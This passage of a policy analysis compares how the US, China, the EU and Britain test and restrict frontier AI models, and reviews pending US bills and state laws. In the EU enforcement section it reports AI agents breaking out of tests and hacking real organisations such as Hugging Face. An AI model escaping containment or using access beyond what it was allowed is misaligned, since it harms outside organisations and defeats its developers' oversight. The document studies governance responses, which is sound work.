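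Conner worries most about abuse. He says the government could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, or demand political changes to a model as a condition of release. He offers no evidence that either has happened. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo* would forbid demanding political changes, but a developer would have to come forward and prove that the government had done so. Paramount and Nexstar did not attempt this when the FCC pressured them.

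The administration describes these as voluntary partnerships to deal with a real danger, and it has good evidence for part of this. According to its developer, Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Trump rejected a longer review period because he thought it would slow companies down, and he signed the clause disclaiming a licensing requirement. Officials lifted the export controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised closer cooperation.

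The two sides also agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Conner thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. Most of the dispute is therefore about who writes the rules and whether they are public.

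The charge was literally true of Anthropic for 18 days, when it needed a licence to serve foreigners. It was true in practice of OpenAI for the 12 days between its limited preview and the go-ahead. It is harder to tell whether the charge has described the system since August, because the framework is secret and the Commerce Department does not publish is-informed letters, so it could have sent others without the public knowing.

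### The tester moves towards the White House

CAISI has never been independent by law. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But its staff were technical specialists at some distance from the White House, and they published some of their findings.

Both protections weakened in 2026. The centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

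On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration would move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

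On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings, perhaps to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs.

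The move makes mission creep easier, although it is not creep itself because it does not widen what the centre may test. An official who wants a test for political slant, or wants to suppress an awkward result, now has fewer people to persuade. The plaintiffs in the Plan B dispute won largely because FDA scientists had put their views in writing, but a judge comparing the government's reasons with CAISI's findings would now have much less written material. CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable's safeguards, for example, reached the public through Anthropic.

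The centre had already lost some of its importance. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. The NSA knows far more about hacking than most civilian agencies, but it also breaks into foreign computers and could use what it learns about a model for that purpose. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use and disclosure, which could place real limits on use, but the public has not seen them.

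### The September accord

In the following months the administration turned to a different danger, models that hack into systems on their own. OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers had reported AI agents behaving in unintended ways. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and published what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

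The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends), give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its text leaves room for a later law, suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

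The accord extends federal attention beyond people who misuse a model to the model's own behaviour, and beyond tests before release to controls throughout development. This is not mission creep either, because the harms are closely related, both involving hacking, and no release depends on compliance. It would become mission creep if officials started to treat a missed commitment as grounds for delaying a model.

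In October the president's new Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, began work and told developers to report incidents. The scheme is voluntary, but the force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord had set no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

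| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

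The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Their reports go to a committee of the company's own board. That makes it harder for the government to reuse the reports for other purposes, but it also means the public may never learn what the auditors found.

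## Rules for testing AI models in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

American officials have tested frontier models by agreement and, for 18 days, restricted two of them under an export law. China has required an assessment before public release since August 2023, and in August 2026 the European Union gained powers to evaluate and restrict models. Britain's testing institute works without a statute, and in 2025 a minister narrowed its remit simply by announcing the change.

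### China's assessment before release

On 10 July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures cover services for the public in mainland China but not models that a company uses only internally. According to Carvao, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". The April draft would have applied these requirements to every provider. The final text is narrower, but a chatbot that discusses any subject would almost certainly still meet the criteria.

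China's trigger for testing predates the chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, traces it through the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic media. Regulators have reused the same phrase for each new kind of product.

China's procedure works much like licensing, although the regulator calls it a filing. Provincial and then national officials review each filing, and a service may not open to the public until they accept it. Services that only call a model already on the register have a lighter duty to register with local officials.

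### What the Chinese standard tests

A national standard tells companies what to assess. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry. It lists 31 risks in five categories:

- content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods (8 risks)
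- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age (9)
- commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaks of trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy (7)
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information (2)

The company builds its own banks of test questions, draws samples from them and checks the model's answers.

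| What the company tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | at least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | refuses no more than 5% |

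The main question bank must have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 for each other risk. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist core values. The tests cover training data too, and the company may not train on a source if more than 5% of its material is "illegal and unhealthy".

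The standard is formally a recommendation, and the question-bank sizes are in an appendix of reference methods. But regulators can use it when they handle filings, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. The editor of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

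### Content tests behind a gate

China's political tests are not mission creep. Article 1 of the measures, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, lists national security and the "social public interests" among their purposes, and Chinese regulators have long counted political content under both. The Chinese case is therefore not evidence that weapons tests tend to turn into political ones, but it does show how a content test works once companies need approval to release their models.

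The political list can grow without any change to the rules. Four of the five categories end with a catch-all, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". Under the rules, companies should also update the question banks at least monthly and the keywords at least weekly. A newly sensitive subject can therefore enter the tests within a month, without an official decision that anyone could challenge.

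A model cannot pass by avoiding politics either. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. An answer that contains one of the 31 risks would fail the first test. The limit on refusals protects users from a model that blocks too much, and a similar limit could be useful in a weapons test. Combined with a list of political risks, however, the limit pushes developers to train a model to give acceptable answers. The standard recommends this, suggesting that developers use the question bank to optimise the model. American broadcasters who feared losing their licences at renewal also avoided trouble in advance, but a developer can build that caution into the model itself.

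Sampling 1,000 answers and requiring 90% to be clean would work for almost any subject, and it takes the same effort for defamation as for farm policy. An agency that already runs such a test can therefore add a political category just by extending an appendix. A percentage pass mark suits speech, where a regulator may tolerate some bad answers, but it suits weapons badly because one complete recipe could be enough for an attack. The list of 31 risks does not include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, although its items on terrorism and national security might cover some of it.

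China's generative AI register listed 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it listed 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The September and October filings included three services that run on phones and one that imitates human companionship, a type of product that got its own rules in July. Officials also police products after release. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 products.

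### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in every member state, does not require developers to get approval before releasing general-purpose models. A developer whose model has "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may release the model without waiting for an answer. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

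The EU AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, covering risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Its preamble gives the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as an example. The Commission could therefore ask a developer about speech without going beyond the statute, much as the FCC could under the public-interest standard.

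A voluntary code of practice from 2025 makes the duties more specific. Developers who sign it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than American state laws do. The state laws mostly define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the European definition also includes environmental harm and violations of rights.

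One advantage of the broad definition is that the Commission would not need a new law to ask about a danger nobody foresaw in 2024. But the authority criterion for mission creep then rules out few questions, because nearly any question about a powerful model's effect on society falls within the definition. A developer that thinks a question is too political would have to object on grounds of fundamental rights or proportionality instead.

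### Who can move the threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a model could come under the strictest duties partly because it is popular.

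The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of an EU law without a full vote. It could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or lower it if better algorithms made small models dangerous. It can also revise the criteria for designating smaller models.

The Act lets the Commission use this power only to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and the Commission cannot change the definition of systemic risk or the duties themselves. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the power.

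These checks favour the Commission when nobody acts. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The power lasts five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Opponents of the power must therefore gather the votes to end it, whereas a normal sunset clause would require its supporters to gather the votes to keep it.

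### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to rely on what companies tell it for most models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November that asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' declarations, for instance about how much computing power they used.

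The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests also covered copyright. Copyright is unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the Act has a separate copyright duty for general-purpose models, so the office had the authority to ask about it.

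In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken out of tests. OpenAI said its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said a model under test had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Uuk adds that the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

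On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Act reaches tests inside companies

The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this puts the two incidents outside the Commission's powers, since both happened during tests. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. Google disclosed a similar breach in September. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal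 experts were unsure how far the Commission's powers extend.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An agent's accidental escape does not easily fit that definition, even if the agent hacks a real company.

The Commission's better argument is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Under the Act's preamble, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and both companies already sell powerful models in Europe. An escape is evidence of how well a company understands what its models can do. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more broadly that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

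Much will probably depend on which model escaped. If the company later sold that model or a closely related one, the Commission can examine the risk assessment without regulating the test itself. If the company never released the model, the exemption seems hard to get around, however serious the breach. Under the criteria for mission creep, the law was written to address this harm, but the Commission's authority to act is in doubt.

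The FCC solved a similar problem with CALEA's exemption for information services by reading the exemption narrowly, and a court deferred to that reading. The EU's Court of Justice does not have to defer to the Commission on what the law means. It can also cancel or reduce any fine, so a fined company can get a definite answer. Even before a fine, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request for information. OpenAI had no comparable document to challenge when American officials asked it to delay GPT-5.6.

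### Britain's change of remit

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models. Its first plan included research on dangerous capabilities and on AI's effects on society. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. CSIS treats this change of name, and the renaming of the American institute as CAISI, as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety.

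The institute tests models only with developers' consent. It cannot demand access or block a release, and a company that dislikes a question can refuse to answer it and launch anyway. The announcement therefore mainly determined how the institute spends its own money and staff time. It still has some value, because a government tester is most likely to be accused of censorship when it examines bias and free speech, and developers may share an unreleased model more readily with an institute that has promised to avoid those subjects.

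The promise is a weak limit on scope. The minister made it without a vote, and a successor can withdraw it the same way. A court would be unlikely to enforce a promise made in a press release. The FDA's policy of leaving laboratory-designed tests alone lasted for decades, and the agency was still free to drop it in 2024.

The announcement narrowed the institute's remit in some respects but widened it in another, by creating a team with the Home office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse images. These harms are serious, but they are quite different from the catastrophic risks that the institute was set up to study.

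The limits of the institute's remit are also loose. In July 2025, researchers at the institute and several universities published a study that tested how well chatbots could change the political opinions of almost 77,000 British participants. Persuasion is a reasonable security concern because a hostile state could exploit it, but it is also closely related to free speech, and no statute settles whether it falls within the institute's remit.

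None of this does much harm while the institute cannot stop anyone from releasing a model. The looseness also helps, because the institute could turn to runaway agents without waiting for Parliament. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models. If a law let the institute hold back a release, Kyle's announcement would not bind it, so Parliament would have to exclude bias and free speech in the law itself.

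## The frontier AI bills before the US Congress

The United States has no law on frontier models yet, but members of Congress have written several bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious contenders as of 4 December 2026: Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

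None of the frontier AI bills before Congress is close to becoming law. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The June draft

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it is 269 pages long. The draft would have required developers of frontier models to publish safety information, and the larger ones to hire federally licensed auditors. It gave the government no power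 to block a model.

It also covered subjects far from catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, employers would have had to state in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate its share of the job losses. The Commerce Secretary would have studied how the government "encourages or pressures" AI companies over content moderation and recommended laws to give people redress against unlawful censorship.

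Neither provision would have widened the tests. The layoff rule applied to employers, and the study would have examined government pressure on speech, one of the main dangers of a testing mandate. The study's weakness was its choice of investigator. Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its models.

A less noticeable gap in the draft mattered more for its scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike those in the state laws it drew on, did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. An official could therefore have counted many small frauds together as a catastrophe.

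In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed. He still opposed passing it as written, because for three years it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No earlier federal statute had used that phrase to override state law.

### What the FRONTIER Act covers

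On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo (2026) in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. They left out the layoff notices and the censorship study, and they restored the single-incident rule. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

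- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

Officials cannot add to this list. To test for political slant, they would have to connect it to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

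The standard companies must meet is looser. Their precautions must ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill does not define benefits. An assessor could therefore have to judge which uses of a model are worthwhile. Before 1962, FDA reviewers took a similar step when they began weighing a drug's effectiveness to judge its safety.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes more duties on larger companies. Any developer of such a model must publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year and register. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion in spending must also hire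 an "independent verification organization" to assess its precautions at least every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies fall into the top group.

An Under Secretary of Commerce can raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them keeps ordinary models from coming under the law as computing gets cheaper. But a dangerous model trained with less computation would stay outside the law until Congress acted, which is why the Canary essay proposes reversing the rule. A regulator that can move thresholds in both directions, as the European Commission can, is better able to respond to changes in the danger but can also bring more companies under the law.

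The Under Secretary would have more influence over the verifiers, because the office would license them, approve their methods and revoke their licences on listed grounds. It could also make any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the scheme. The FCC influenced the television networks through the stations it licensed, and a determined official could try to influence AI developers through their verifiers in the same way. The list of harms would make an improper demand easier to recognise, but a verifier that depends on its licence might not complain.

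The bill lets only officials with a "specific need to know" see developers' incident reports, and it exempts verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests. It does not limit what the reports may be used for, so nothing in it would stop the department from using a safety report in a trade dispute. State attorneys general may also request the reports.

### Emergency orders

Under section 8 of the July bill, the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company uses only internally. The procedure is as follows:

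1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
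4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

The Secretary must tell Congress about every order within three days and must lift it once the risk has passed. The order must also state what would end it. This requirement helps protect against leverage conditions, because a promise of investment or computing power has no bearing on whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

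The bill leaves a gap in judicial review during the first 45 days. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no court ever reviews it on ordinary grounds. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so the whole episode could happen again under this bill without a judge reviewing it. The Secretary would at least have to allege a danger on the scale of 50 casualties and show the developer the evidence at any hearing, and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

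The bill makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed another way. No other bill responds as directly to the export directive against Anthropic, but officials could evade this provision because it applies only when they act wholly or substantially because of such a risk. The June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different reason. Officials might also repeat their request that OpenAI delay a release, and the bill would only make that request unenforceable, which it already was.

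The Canary essay finds other weaknesses in the bill, which appropriates no money, gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents, and drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. Only the verifiers must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, so the referral duty covers about five companies, even though the power to stop a model covers every frontier developer.

Supporters of the bill stress flexibility and uniform rules. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases that Congress cannot write perfect rules for a technology that changes this fast, and that competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" will do better. The July text makes verifiers only partly accountable in this sense, because it protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the victim proves wilful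 misconduct. The main penalty for poor work is therefore losing the licence.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

### Approval before release

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" that would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent verifiers for testing.

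The case for requiring approval is that some releases cannot be undone. If a company publishes a model's weights, a regulator cannot retrieve the copies by ordering the company to stop. A regulator that can only stop models also has to find out about a danger in time, whereas under MONITOR the developer has to come to the regulator first.

But each new model would then give officials another chance to ask for something, as each merger did at the FCC. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased. Under FRONTIER, inaction favours the developer, because every order expires unless the Secretary justifies it again. A deadline after which a model counts as cleared would reduce the difference. Officials could still threaten to stop a model under FRONTIER, but they would have to be willing to claim publicly that it could kill or injure 50 people, whereas they could delay an application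 without making any such claim.

### Government evaluators or private verifiers

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Jacobs's office published the plan on 19 November as *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy is a Utah Republican, which makes this the only bipartisan bill of the three.

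Private verifiers have a conflict of interest because the companies they assess hire them. Bullock expects auditors under Illinois's law to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Federal licensing, as in FRONTIER, could limit this conflict if the licensing office is competent. Government evaluators do not need the company's business, and they would see a model while it was still in development.

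They would also see other information, such as trade secrets and the company's plans, and they would answer to an official who can block the product. In October the administration planned to move senior officials from its testing centre to the White House. An evaluator who reports to a political office could pass on information unrelated to safety, or hear which results the office would prefer. Verifiers are somewhat more independent of the government, although it still licenses them. SAFE AI therefore needs a use limitation more than the other bills do.

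The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability covers some of the same harms as pre-deployment testing without giving an official the power to block a release, because victims bring the cases and courts decide them.

Hashim and colleagues think SAFE AI is the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while the Secretary's emergency power to halt models would begin almost at once. The Secretary could therefore probably halt models more than a year before the standards for judging them applied.

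### A power over the speed of development

SAFE AI also goes beyond testing. It would let CAISI require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues interpret the oversight provision as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people directing the work. Supporters can argue that a test before release comes too late if the danger arises inside the laboratory.

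If Congress passed this clause, using it would not be mission creep by CAISI, because the authority would be explicit and opponents would have had a chance to vote against it or narrow it. That is much better than an agency reading such a power into an old phrase, as the FCC did with "the public interest."

The power is still broad, even though it is openly authorised. The clause, as Hashim and colleagues quote it, does not specify the permitted rate or define inputs, which could mean computing power, data or even staff. An official could use it to hold back one company while a rival caught up, or offer a looser limit in return for a favour. The courts would offer limited protection against this, because neither *Loper Bright* nor the major questions doctrine does much to constrain a power that Congress has granted so clearly and broadly.

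Congress could limit the power in the same law that grants it, as it did when it gave the FDA authority over tobacco. For example, it might forbid CAISI from setting growth bounds for any purpose except keeping people in control of AI research.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower law. Politico obtained a confidential draft that the company had shown to lawmakers and reported on it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department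 within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

The department could not then issue an order itself. It would have to ask a federal court for one, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The evaluators would certify their own competence, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model.

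Critics objected most loudly to the threshold. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that the threshold lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. The July FRONTIER bill uses the same figures, also with the word "imminent", so the objection that 50 casualties is too many applies to both bills.

Anthropic's list of harms is the narrower part. It omits chemical weapons, so it would not cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent unless the model had also escaped control or carried out a cyberattack. Smaller harms, such as a model breaking into a hospital's network and causing ten deaths, would not meet either bill's threshold.

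The court procedure attracted stronger criticism. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the judge would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft would probably make court orders against models harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that if AI changes quickly, only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

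This draft does the most to prevent mission creep, because a closed list of harms and a decision by a judge leave officials little to bargain with. Hashim sees it as the work of a company protecting itself after a capricious government targeted it. Both may be true, and the rules on evaluators show how far the draft favors companies. Letting evaluators certify themselves does little to restrain the government and makes the tests worse. Hashim does think the draft is better than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

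Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### The five proposals compared

A dash in the table marks a point that Hashim's articles and the press accounts of Anthropic's draft leave open.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
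|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Deaths, serious injuries or major property damage | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident, through three listed routes | Dangerous models | Unacceptable danger, and loss of human oversight | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, imminent and through three narrower routes |
| Models and firms | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, with more duties above $500 million | Over 10^26 operations, with duties rising by revenue and spending | Advanced models | Frontier models | Frontier models |
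| Outside testers | Licensed verifiers | Licensed verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside firms | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Release | No approval or block | No approval, but the Secretary can stop a model | Needs approval | Must meet government standards, and the Secretary can block | No approval, but a court can block |
| Deadlines on a block | No power to block | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | – | – | – |
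| Appeal | No power to block | Hearing, then court after a final order | – | – | Court decides first |
| Limit on conditions | – | Order must end when the risk does | – | – | – |
| Limit on use of data | Redactions in published reports | Need-to-know access to incident reports, but no use limitation | – | – | – |
| Who may widen scope | CAISI recommends new definitions, Commerce writes rules | Congress alone can add harms or lower thresholds | – | CAISI can bound growth and inputs | Congress alone |
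| Expiry | Override of state law ends after three years | None | – | – | – |

### What the states already require

Three states have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois also require large developers to disclose their owners, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires approval before a model is released.

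These laws leave little room for mission creep, but they also can't achieve much. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. He thinks the Commerce Department could, because it has experience writing detailed technical rules. But the same rule-making power could let a federal agency expand its questions.

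The July FRONTIER bill would have permanently overridden state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Rep. Scott Peters, a cosponsor, favours uniform standards over fifty different sets of rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office). The Canary essay warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, the override could survive, leaving neither federal nor state disclosure rules in force. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with an override of state laws. None of the three December bills would displace stronger state laws, so a developer could satisfy the federal regulator and still face a stricter rule in California.

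## Why scope expanded and which limits held

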